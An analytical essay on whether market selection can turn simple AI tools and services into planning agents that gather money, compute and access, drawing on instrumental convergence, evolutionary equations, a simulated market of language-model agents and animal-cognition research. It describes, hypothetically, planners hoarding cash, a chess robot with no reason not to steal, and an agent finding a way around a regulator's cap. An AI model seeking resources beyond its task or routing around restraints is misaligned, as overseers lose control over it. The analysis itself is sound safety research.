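# Whether competitive selection turns non-agentic AI systems into goal-directed resource seekers

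## Tools, agents and two routes to gathering resources

Resource seeking, in an AI system, is action that gains or keeps money, computing power, data, access or other generally useful things. According to the best-known arguments, a capable system with a goal will seek resources because it works out that they would help. Competition can lead to similar behaviour without any reasoning. If companies keep and copy the systems that do well, and systems with more resources do well more often, then systems that gather resources will spread, however they work internally. Whether competition can also produce the reasoning is an open question. If it can, a market that starts with simple tools and services could end up with systems that plan, and that seek resources because they plan.

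In an invented market for office supplies, two thousand small purchasing services compete for customers. Each service takes an order, finds a supplier, pays, bills the customer and stops, without planning beyond that order. The services differ only in a setting for how much cash to keep before passing the rest of their income to the companies that run them. Half keep enough to last five days without income, because a programmer left a default value in place, and half keep enough for twenty. Because customers sometimes pay late, a service with the small reserve has a 10 per cent chance each month of running out of cash and closing, compared with 1 per cent for a service with the large reserve. Newcomers replace the closed services, each copying a surviving service picked at random. The ratio of large reserves to small therefore grows by a tenth every month (0.99 divided by 0.90). About 76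 per cent of the services hold the large reserve after one year, and about 91 per cent after two. Over the two years, the average reserve rises from 12.5 days to almost 19, although no service has learnt anything and nobody need have wanted bigger reserves.

Suppose a purchasing agent in the same market is told to keep a customer's stockroom full for a year at the lowest cost. It forecasts that the customer will pay late at some point, a supplier will then refuse to ship, and the shelves will be empty, so it starts holding back cash in January. An accountant could not tell this agent from a service with the twenty-day setting by looking only at their bank balances.

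The agent and the services behave differently once the market changes. If a bank starts offering cheap overnight credit, so that late payment no longer bankrupts anyone, the agent redoes its forecast and reduces its cash reserve. The services keep holding twenty days of cash until rivals with smaller reserves displace them, which may take years. The agent can also find methods that no setting covers, such as asking the customer for a deposit. For the services to do the same, one copy would first have to start asking for deposits by accident, and then do well enough for others to copy it.

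### The basic terms

A *tool*, such as a program that lists suppliers by price, returns an output on request and leaves any action to its user. A *service* does the job itself, within a fixed scope and budget, and stops when the job is done. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured very advanced AI as a large collection of such services, with no natural centre and with agents as one class of product among them.

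A *myopic system* is one whose training rewards it for the present step only. For example, a supplier-picking program is myopic if its training score depends only on the saving on the current order, and not on whether the supplier goes bankrupt next month. The term describes only what training rewards, not everything the finished system does to the world. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) mentions that, under some training procedures, even simple predictive algorithms can shift their users' interests when their task was only to predict them.

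An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting to what happens along the way. *Planning* is choosing an action by predicting its consequences several steps ahead. *Instrumental reasoning* is valuing something because it helps to reach a further goal, as the purchasing agent values cash. A system can plan without seeking resources. For example, a chess program can look twenty moves ahead without assigning value to anything outside the board. The services in the office-supplies market accumulate cash without planning or instrumental reasoning.

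### Agency in degrees

Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories, and researchers have not agreed on the boundaries. *The AI Agent Index (2025)*, a survey of agentic systems and their developers' safety disclosures, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted and does not propose one. The traditional definition counts anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes thermostats, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out. That paper instead places systems on a spectrum. A system is more agentic if it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or lets a language model decide what the program does next.

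Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and name four characteristics that increase it: how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world without a human in between, how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how far its decisions depend on one another over time. In their example, someone compiling a literature review with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the result, while a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. In their view, operating without supervision is not enough to make a system agentic. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but their actions affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues do not consider them agentic.

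In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on the environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. Newer systems have long since overtaken the four they profile, but the pattern in those profiles is still useful.

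| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, but it has the lowest goal complexity score of the four systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher, although they say it lacks the active reasoning needed to break up a sufficiently complex request. The scale grades the goals a system can handle, not its ability to plan. Efficacy also varies separately. Their example compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The same underlying model can also have a very different profile after somebody connects it to new tools.

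Any claim about selection depends on whether a system predicts the consequences of its actions, which is a separate question from how much autonomy and efficacy it has. Suppose that purchasing services in the invented market gradually come to run without a clerk's approval, because clerks are expensive. The services have gained autonomy and efficacy, and a journalist might well report that agents are taking over, even if none of them predicts the consequences of its actions.

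It can be hard to tell whether a system plans. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) ranks systems by how they model outcomes, from association (what tends to go with what), through intervention (what would follow if the system acted), to the counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise). Planning requires at least intervention, but a system with a rich enough set of associations can look much the same from outside. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) leaves open whether the program represents long-term consequences and acts in light of them.

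According to the same work, a planner could consist of many parts that do not plan. Forecasting, cash-management and ordering services might together form a system that predicts a shortage and saves for it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also locates agency in a combination, in this case of properties already found in different kinds of older software: long-running services persist, background programs act unprompted, planners pursue objectives and distributed systems operate in open settings. The paper describes current agents as new because one general-purpose system has all four properties.

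Everyday usage relies on a rougher test. One commenter on the blog post *Tools want to become agents* proposes that a tool does nothing by default, while an agent is active. Another says the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle, which seems right. The commenters class a driverless car as an agent and a calculator as a tool, and one of them decides, after some thought, that the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner is not an agent.

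### Why many goals make resources useful

The argument that planners will tend to gather resources is called *instrumental convergence*. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", and he illustrated the claim with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explained that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoals of getting both, and its goal gives it no reason not to steal them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Resources, among other things, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to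 pursue them. Bostrom added that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to acquire or use them, or for agents that compete with others of similar power, which is the situation in a crowded market.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive", observing that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing serves many of their goals. The same distinction applies to the two kinds of buyer in the office-supplies market. The purchasing agent holds cash because, like a person filing a tax return, it has worked out what would happen if it didn't. The twenty-day setting is closer to an appetite, present because systems that had it lasted longer.

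Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He therefore assumes that planners exist and considers what they will want. Engineers may build such planners directly, in which case instrumental convergence, if it is sound, applies without competition. The claim about selection requires showing that competition itself produces planners from systems that do not plan.

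### The claim in three links

In *competitive selection*, people or markets keep and copy the variants that do better, and their rivals lose out. The argument that this process turns simple systems into resource seekers has three steps.

1. Selection acts on AI systems. Variants differ, copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect which variants people copy.
2. That selection favours planning. Variants that predict the consequences of their actions do better than variants that do not, by enough to pay for the extra computing and the extra mistakes.
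3. The planners it favours seek resources. Their goals and situations make money, computing power or access worth pursuing beyond what the task in hand requires.

The office-supplies market is designed to have the first link. The reserve setting varies, copies inherit it, and it determines which businesses stay open. Real AI systems are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, though Dan Hendrycks assumes they do in an evolutionary argument about AI.

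It is harder to assume that selection favours planning, even in an invented market. As long as customers go on paying late at the same rate, a fixed rule such as "keep twenty days' cash" achieves most of what the agent's forecasts would, and it costs almost nothing to run. Omohundro (2009) made an early argument for the other side in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript. He said that economic competition and natural selection both push agents towards rationality, because rivals find and exploit any inconsistency. For example, suppose a purchasing service prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a small fee at every switch. Suppliers can keep it switching until its money is gone.

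Omohundro added that these pressures act only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. The rationality they favor requires only consistent preferences, which a system can have without foresight. The service can cure its circular preference by adopting a fixed ranking of three suppliers, without looking ahead. Drexler argues in his report that trivial agents readily satisfy the formal conditions for this sort of rationality. An argument that selection favors planning needs a further premise, such as a changing environment, long tasks, or the economic case that tools lose to agents.

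Even where selection favors planners, they might not seek resources. An agent that must fill one order by Friday for under 500 dollars may plan the purchase carefully, but it has no use for cash it could spend only next month. An agent with a year-long assignment does have a use for reserves, so whether the surviving planners seek resources depends largely on what sort of goals they have.

If all three links hold, the two routes join, and selection produces the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Companies could then end up with a resource-seeking agent without intending to build one, by starting with tools and services and keeping whatever sold best. If one cautious developer built only bounded services, that would offer limited protection, since rivals' planners could displace them. The systems would also respond differently to restraint. If a regulator caps cash balances, a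 planner may immediately identify prepaid stock as a substitute that falls outside the cap.

If only the first link holds, resources still accumulate, but without foresight, as a plant's roots grow towards water without predicting drought. Biologists call such directed growth a tropism. Drexler borrows the word to argue that the goals Bostrom listed can arise as tropisms, and that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a will. The accumulation could still do real damage, since two thousand services that each hold twenty days' cash take that money out of use whether or not any of them plans ahead. But no service would devise a way around the cap on balances. The cap would fail only if some service already happened to keep its wealth in prepaid stock and others then copied it, and the regulator would have time to notice while this happened. Customers and operators could also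 change the outcome by changing what they reward, because those rewards are the only source of the behaviour.

A mixed outcome is also possible, in which selection favours planning but customers keep buying short, closed tasks. The market would then fill with capable planners that have little reason to gather resources. Any hoarding among them would still be the kind a plant does, left over from settings that helped their predecessors survive.

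## How selection acts on AI systems

Biologists have a short test for whether a population evolves by selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. *Differential success.* Different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that also leave many.

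The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and he accepted cultural transmission as well as genetic. He did not require scarcity either, so two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

The heredity condition requires offspring to resemble their parents in success, not just in traits. Lewontin's 1985 restatement, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, is looser and requires only that offspring resemble their parents in some traits. Suppose a company copies a rival's prompt word for word, but the prompt works well only with a model the company doesn't use. The copy has the same wording but not the same success, so selection can't build on that prompt.

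AI systems go through at least four processes in which people or programs keep some variants and drop others.

| Process | What varies | What decides | What the next version inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | Small changes to one model's parameters | A score on training examples | Every parameter, apart from the small change |
| Choice among trained versions | Finished models | Developers' tests and public rankings | The chosen model's parameters, exactly |
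| Copying of prompts and surrounding software | Instructions, tools and code | Other developers' choices | Text, either exact or edited |
| Products in a market | Features, prices and ways of working | Revenue and users | Whatever rivals can see and imitate |

### How faithful the copies are

Ordinary training fits the three conditions worst. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a single model rather than comparing rival ones. It estimates which small change to each parameter would have improved the score, and makes that change. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that such an update has the same mathematical form as natural selection, and that the equation for a population becomes the equation for one model as the population's members cluster around their average. But Frank offers this as a notation for change,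 not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't make a training run a contest between variants. Learners do compete in some methods, such as population-based training, which trains many models side by side and copies the better ones.

Developers also choose among finished models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers is better. The site allowed a few companies to test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred, and Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Copying the chosen model is trivial, since every server can run the same file. Its winning score is less heritable, because the highest of 27 noisy scores is partly due to luck, which copies don't inherit.

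Outside developers then modify the models that companies release. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced parents and offspring among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs did. Parent and child listed different licences in about 15 per cent of cases and different tasks in 23 per cent. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must be changing the offspring in similar ways. These comparisons use the models' descriptions, not their behaviour, but *PhyloLM* (2024) recovered known family relationships between language models with methods borrowed from genetics, which suggests that related models also behave similarly.

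A model can also inherit abilities from an older model when a developer trains it on text the older model wrote, but this passes them on much less reliably. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) analyses a minimal version in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Rare abilities disappear first, even though nothing selects against them. Mixing in verified real examples helps, but an ability that appears in one example in 10,000 still has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing at all in a batch of 10,000. Trained networks also added biases. Some spread probability onto things they had never seen, while an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs. A planning ability that appeared only occasionally in the older model's text could be lost this way without anybody noticing.

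Prompts and surrounding software are easier to copy, and people copy them often. An agent skill is a file of instructions, often with code, that a developer adds to an agent to give it a new ability. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, ran a clone detector over 137,470 public skills and found that two-thirds had at least one clone. Of the 1.06 million pairs of clones, 95 per cent were skills by different authors. Some copies are exact, such as a 20,056-character skill for handling Word documents that Anthropic published and another user reposted. Others add to the original, as when one author appended about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill, including an instruction to load a personal context file, and left the original workflow unchanged.

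Skills vary and their copies inherit the differences, but it is less clear that the better ones spread. Zhu and colleagues report that higher-quality variants had superseded 67 per cent of the skills in families with a shared name, but the older versions were still in the collection. Selection among skills may therefore be fairly weak, or may favour something other than quality, such as a high search ranking.

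Copying is less neutral when a language model rewrites the text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each model in a chain received a text from the previous one and passed on its own version. The texts drifted towards particular levels of properties such as toxicity and length, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Prompts that models repeatedly rewrite might acquire new traits in the same way, even without competition.

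### Selection without reasoning

The idea that market competition can select good practices without anyone understanding them is much older than AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise, though they were just lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, even though no traveller has changed course.

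Alchian argued that firms survive because of the profits they actually make, however they came to make them. A firm needs to do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't need to make the largest possible profit. In his example, wages rise and every employer might tell a researcher that it had not adjusted its workforce. The average firm would still come to use less labour, because firms that already used less would be more likely to survive.

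He accepted that businesspeople sometimes reason, but he started with blind chance to see how much it could explain, and then added people who imitate success and experiment. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to selection. A company can also innovate by accident, when it copies a rival badly and the mistake turns out to be useful.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had neglected how successful behaviour gets copied. If a firm succeeds by accident, its rivals may not know what to imitate. This objection is weaker for software, because a company that copies a whole prompt also copies the sentence that makes it work, even if nobody knows which sentence that is. But the objection still applies when a company can see only a competitor's finished product.

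Alchian also warned that a firm's long survival doesn't prove it had foresight, because with enough firms, some will last for years by chance alone. And the economy can select only from actions that somebody has tried. So competition can spread planners once some exist, but something else has to produce the first ones.

### The arithmetic of a spreading trait

The *Price equation* separates the part of a change that comes from unequal copying from the part that comes from changes made during copying. In the form that Frank gives, with z for the trait,

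Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z̄ is the trait's average in the population and Δz̄ is its change over one round. For each variant, w is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between the variant and its copies. The first term, a covariance, is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, an average weighted by the number of copies, covers all changes to the trait in transmission. The equation is true by definition, so it can divide the total change into these two terms but can't show that selection favours anything.

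Suppose that purchasing software has 100 deployments, 20 of which plan, and that companies copy the planners 1.3 times as often as the rest. The next round then has 26 planners for every 80 non-planners, so the planners' share rises from 20 to 24.5 per cent. In the equation, let z be 1 for a planner and 0 for a non-planner, so that z̄ is the planners' share. Then w is 1.226 for planners and 0.943 for the others, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.226 − 0.943), or 0.045. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. If the advantage stays the same, the share rises to 29.7, 35.5, 41.7 and 48.1 per cent over the next four rounds and reaches 54.7 per cent in the sixth.

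Engineers borrow from better products without waiting for their own to fail. Suppose that in every round they add planning to one in ten of the copies that lack it. After the unequal copying, 75.5 per cent of deployments still don't plan, so the second term is 0.1 × 0.755, or about 0.075. The planners' share rises from 20 to 32.1 per cent in one round and passes half in the third. Most of the first round's increase comes from the engineers' changes. An observer who attributed the whole increase to unequal copying would conclude that companies copy planners 1.9 times as often as non-planners, when the true figure is 1.3.

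The second term can also be negative. If engineers remove planning from about 18.5 per cent of the planners' copies, perhaps because it costs too much to run, they cancel the effect of selection and the share of planners stays at 20 per cent.

Feature copying matters most when planners are rare. Starting from one planner in 10,000, unequal copying alone takes 36 rounds to bring their share above half, but only five if engineers also copy features. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach a similar result in a more general model. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, but a population that also passes on what its members learn does not depend on a rare type multiplying. They add that when a faulty measure guides the search for improvements, a more active search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. Engineers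 who copy a planning feature because it does well in demonstrations could spread it through a market in which it loses money.

### Traits that travel together

Customers choose AI systems for finished orders, quick answers or low bills, and rarely for planning itself. Planning may spread or disappear because it is linked to one of these. It would then be a *correlated trait*, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection.

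The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out how to measure this in 1983. For two traits, the change that selection causes in each average is

Δz̄₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

Δz̄₂ = Cβ₁ + V₂β₂

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two traits, and C is their covariance. Each β is the direct effect of a trait on success, with the other trait held constant. If the second trait has no direct effect on success, β₂ is zero, but the trait's average still changes by Cβ₁. Frank derives the same equations for any number of traits from the first term of the Price equation. They describe how selection changes the averages before copying errors and deliberate edits, so the change lasts only to the extent that copies inherit both traits.

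For AI systems, C comes largely from the underlying model. If a model completes long orders more reliably when it plans, customers who pay for completed orders will spread planning without knowing it. If the same model uses more computing when it plans, a charge for computing will select against planning. A new model could also complete long orders without planning, in which case planning would no longer help and would only add to the cost of computing.

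### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and knew nothing about payments or bankruptcy.

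Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and charged nothing for length. Another had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for each output token (a short piece of text). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", again without mentioning the market.

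An agent in the first market had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and one that was always wrong went bankrupt in its third round. In the second market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

A control condition had no payments. In each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen parents. Prompts still varied and copies still inherited the differences, but success did not affect which agents were removed or copied, so any consistent trend would come from the rewriting. The control therefore isolates the second term of the Price equation. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

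| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Output tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for output tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Each market produced the trait it rewarded, and accuracy also collapsed in the token market, which neither rewarded nor punished it. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong in the control as in the markets, so it comes from the model and not from selection. By the Lande-Arnold equations, if copies inherit both traits, selection that shortens answers by one standard deviation also lowers accuracy by 0.82 of a standard deviation. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from one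 founding agent.

Accuracy also rose in the control, where nothing selected for it, so selection may not explain all of the gain in the market that fined errors. The control's rise was 29 points, about half the market's. This drift is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs could easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. Subtracting the drift from the market's gain would not isolate the effect of selection, because the control replaced two agents per round and the market only 0.74, so the control's prompts were rewritten more. The market's final accuracy of 94 per cent is still significantly higher than the control's 67 per cent (p = 0.041), but the difference in token use, 443 against 383, is not significant. The token market gives clearer evidence of selection, because its accuracy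 and token use fell while the control's drifted upwards.

This demonstrates selection without awareness. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had any information that survival was at stake, so the agents could not have been scheming to survive. Competition still changed the population's behaviour, as it did on Alchian's roads. But the typical agent in the token market did not become solvent. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the final round was still losing 60 units a round, though its ancestors had lost more.

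The experiment could not have shown selection for planning or resource seeking. Each task ended after one answer, nothing an agent did in one round could help it in a later one, and agents could not see their balances or increase them except by answering. Pilgrim and colleagues also used a single model, tuned some settings in a pilot, and chose the copying rule themselves. These choices make the study closer to a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control copying, than to an ecosystem scenario, in which open competition decides which systems are copied.

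The experiment does bear on planning in one respect. The experimenters had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could reason only in its visible answer. Charging for output tokens therefore selected against written reasoning, and an agent that plans in writing would face the same charge. Late prompts in the token market told agents to be "a silent calculator" and to show no steps, while those in the other market told them to work step by step and double-check. Most real AI systems also operate under token charges or limits, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, and customers do not always check the answers.

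No run charged for both tokens and errors, but the final averages allow a rough estimate. At one unit per token and a fine of 500 units per error, an agent that writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6 per cent of the time would pay an average of 473 units per task. One that writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90 per cent of the time would pay 610. The first agent is cheaper as long as the fine is above roughly 340 units. If customers catch only half of the mistakes, the expected fine per error falls to 250 units, and the second agent becomes cheaper.

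## When planning is worth its cost

Planning uses computing power and time, and forecasts can be wrong. To compare it with a cheap fixed response, suppose that a right response earns one unit and a wrong one earns nothing. A service that always responds in the same way is right with probability p, so it earns p on average. A planner is right with probability q and pays a cost c each time, whether or not the plan works, so it earns q − c. Selection favours the planner when

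q − c > p

For example, a planner that is right 95 per cent of the time and spends 0.10 on planning earns 0.85. If the fixed response is right 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.9), it earns 0.90 and wins, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6), the planner wins by 0.25. If companies copy systems in proportion to what the systems earn, then at p = 0.6 they would copy the planner 1.4 times as often as the fixed response, slightly more than the 1.3 in the earlier example of spreading planners. At p = 0.9 they would copy it 0.94 times as often, and planners would slowly disappear. Even a planner that was never wrong would only equal the fixed response at p = 0.9.

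The theory behind this comparison comes mostly from work on animals. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, asks when an organism does better by acting on imperfect information about its surroundings than by always doing the same thing.

### Better rules and unequal mistakes

A planner should be compared with the best simple rule available, which may include several actions. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) points out that most earlier models compare learners with individuals that can perform only one inherited action. Animals commonly have a repertoire of inborn reactions, such as fear of predators, and learning more likely evolved on top of such a repertoire. In the office-supplies market, a service that always orders from supplier A might be right 60 per cent of the time. Adding the rule "if A is out of stock, order from B"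 might make it right 88 per cent of the time, which beats the planner's 0.85 without any forecasting.

The condition also treats all mistakes as equally expensive. Suppose that 5 in 100 toner deliveries fail, and that a service can protect a customer in advance by sending a spare cartridge for 3 dollars. Always sending a spare costs 300 dollars per 100 deliveries. A forecaster that catches 95 per cent of the failures, and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other deliveries, spends only 28.50 dollars on spares but misses one failure in every 400 deliveries. If a missed failure costs the customer 100 dollars, the forecaster's total is 53.50 dollars, and it is the better choice unless forecasting is very expensive. If the customer is a print shop that loses 2,000 dollars, the total is 528.50 dollars, and always sending a spare is better, even though most of the spares are unnecessary,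 because each costs so little compared with a missed failure.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, derive a condition that allows for this. They compare an animal that always defends itself against predators with one that defends itself only when it senses a predator. In simplified notation, the animal that uses its senses wins when

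G(1 − f) − Lm > K

G is what an animal would gain by never defending itself needlessly, and L is what it would lose by never defending itself when a predator was there. The rate of false alarms is f, the rate of missed predators is m, and K is what the animal gives up to maintain its senses. This can be considerable, since a blowfly's retina alone uses 8 per cent of the fly's energy.

In one of their examples, the payoffs make G equal to 5 and L equal to 10. Suppose a jellyfish has touch sensors that reduce its payoff by 1.2, raise false alarms on 27 per cent of safe occasions and miss 27 per cent of predators. The left side of the condition is then about 0.9, so selection removes the jellyfish. If it flees at weaker touches, it might raise false alarms on 49 per cent of safe occasions but miss only 12 per cent of predators. The left side rises to about 1.35, and the jellyfish can spread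 even though it makes more mistakes overall. A mediocre forecaster might similarly survive in a market by being cautious about the expensive mistakes.

The model leaves out learning, and its animals react to cues without looking ahead. But a planner also has to gather information, so it faces the same drawbacks before it makes any plan.

### Long tasks

Correcting mistakes is worth more when one mistake spoils the whole job. Suppose an order takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The order then succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If the system replans after each error and repairs half of them, each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time and the order 60 per cent. Replanning is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 24 per cent of the order's value.

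| Steps in the task | Success without repair | Success with half the errors repaired | Gain, as a share of the task's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 18% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 7% |

The gain from replanning peaks at about 27 steps and then falls, because a system with this error rate rarely finishes a very long task even with repairs. If the underlying model improves to one error per 100 steps, the peak moves to about 138 steps, but the gain on a 20-step order drops to 9 per cent. Better models can therefore reduce the value of replanning, unless customers also give them longer tasks.

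Some repairs don't need foresight, either. A program can resubmit a rejected form by following a rule to try again. If such a rule repairs 40 per cent of errors, the 20-step order succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and a planner that repairs half the errors adds only 6 points. The 24 per cent is therefore the value of the repairs, whether or not the system plans them.

### Which kinds of change favour flexibility

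Godfrey-Smith's own answer to the general question is the *environmental complexity thesis*, which holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity (*Naturalism and teleology*, 1996). A fixed response, like a plant's, is enough in a simple environment, but thinking becomes useful when the environment has many possible states that each call for a different response. The thesis concerns what cognition is for, which may not explain how it began. In *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith still sees value in the thesis while responding to critics who doubt that complexity explains how animals' sensing and movement first came together.

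A complex or changing setting does not by itself favour planners. Change makes fixed responses worse, but it can also make information go out of date. It can therefore lower both p and q, and it favours planners only if p falls more than q. The biologist David Stephens worked on the same problem for learning in 1991. According to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), he concluded that selection favours learning when events change between generations but are regular within one.

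Suppose a purchasing service handles 100 orders before its company replaces it, and at any time only one of two suppliers is reliable. One version of the service always uses the same supplier. Another version learns by splitting its first ten orders between the two, then uses whichever delivered for the rest.

| When the reliable supplier changes | Good orders with a fixed choice | Good orders with learning |
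|---|---|---|
| Never, and the fixed choice is the right one | 100 | 95 |
| At random, each time a new service starts | 50 on average | 95 |
| At random, with every order | 50 on average | 50 on average |

When the reliable supplier changes with every order, the learner gains nothing and still uses resources to keep records. Eliassen and colleagues (2009) found a similar tension in foraging models when they compared foragers that learn how rich each patch of food is with foragers that follow fixed rules or are given perfect information. Learning was most efficient where little changed, but these conditions only partly matched those in which it was most valuable.

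Dridi and Lehmann argue that learning can be an advantage even in a setting that doesn't change between generations, provided that it contains more problems than an animal can inherit responses to. In their model, an animal divides a limited number of memory slots between inborn responses and lessons from recent experience. Suppose a service has 20 slots. Built-in responses are always right, learnt ones are right 80 per cent of the time, and guesses are right half the time. If there are 400 equally common kinds of problem, 20 built-in responses cover only 5 per cent of them, and the service is right 52.5 per cent of the time. If it fills the slots with recent lessons instead, and 80 per cent of the problems it meets are still in memory, it is right 74 per cent of the time. With only 25 kinds of problem, built-in responses would make it right 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than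 learning would.

The lessons are useful only because problems tend to recur soon after the service first receives them. A system that starts with a very large store of good responses also gains less from learning, so the value of learning for AI depends partly on how many good responses the underlying model can already produce.

Fast copying is another substitute for flexibility. Grove (2017) notes that, according to life-history theory, variable surroundings favour organisms that reproduce quickly, and suggests that cognition explains how humans did well despite breeding slowly. If a company rewrites its prompts every week and keeps the best, its services could keep up with a market that changes every few months even though no individual service adapts.

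### Learning and goals without planning

Most of this theory explains why selection would favour learning, which is a weaker claim than that it would favour planning. The service that tries two suppliers and keeps the better one never predicts anything. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* warns that simpler mechanisms can frequently explain the flexible behaviour in animals that researchers often take as evidence of planning. Bergman and Feldman mention a view of learning that comes closer to planning, in which an individual builds a representation of its environment and uses it to predict future states. This requires an environment with regularities and an individual able to capture them. Even then, the individual would count as a planner only if it used its predictions to choose between actions.

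Selection can also favour goals without planning. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson asks why evolution would give individuals a *utility function*, a score for outcomes that guides their choices, rather than fixed responses. He considers a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An inherited preference for one option works only where that option is good, but an individual that scores outcomes by how they affect its expected number of offspring can adapt quickly whatever the payoffs are. It needs only a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities.

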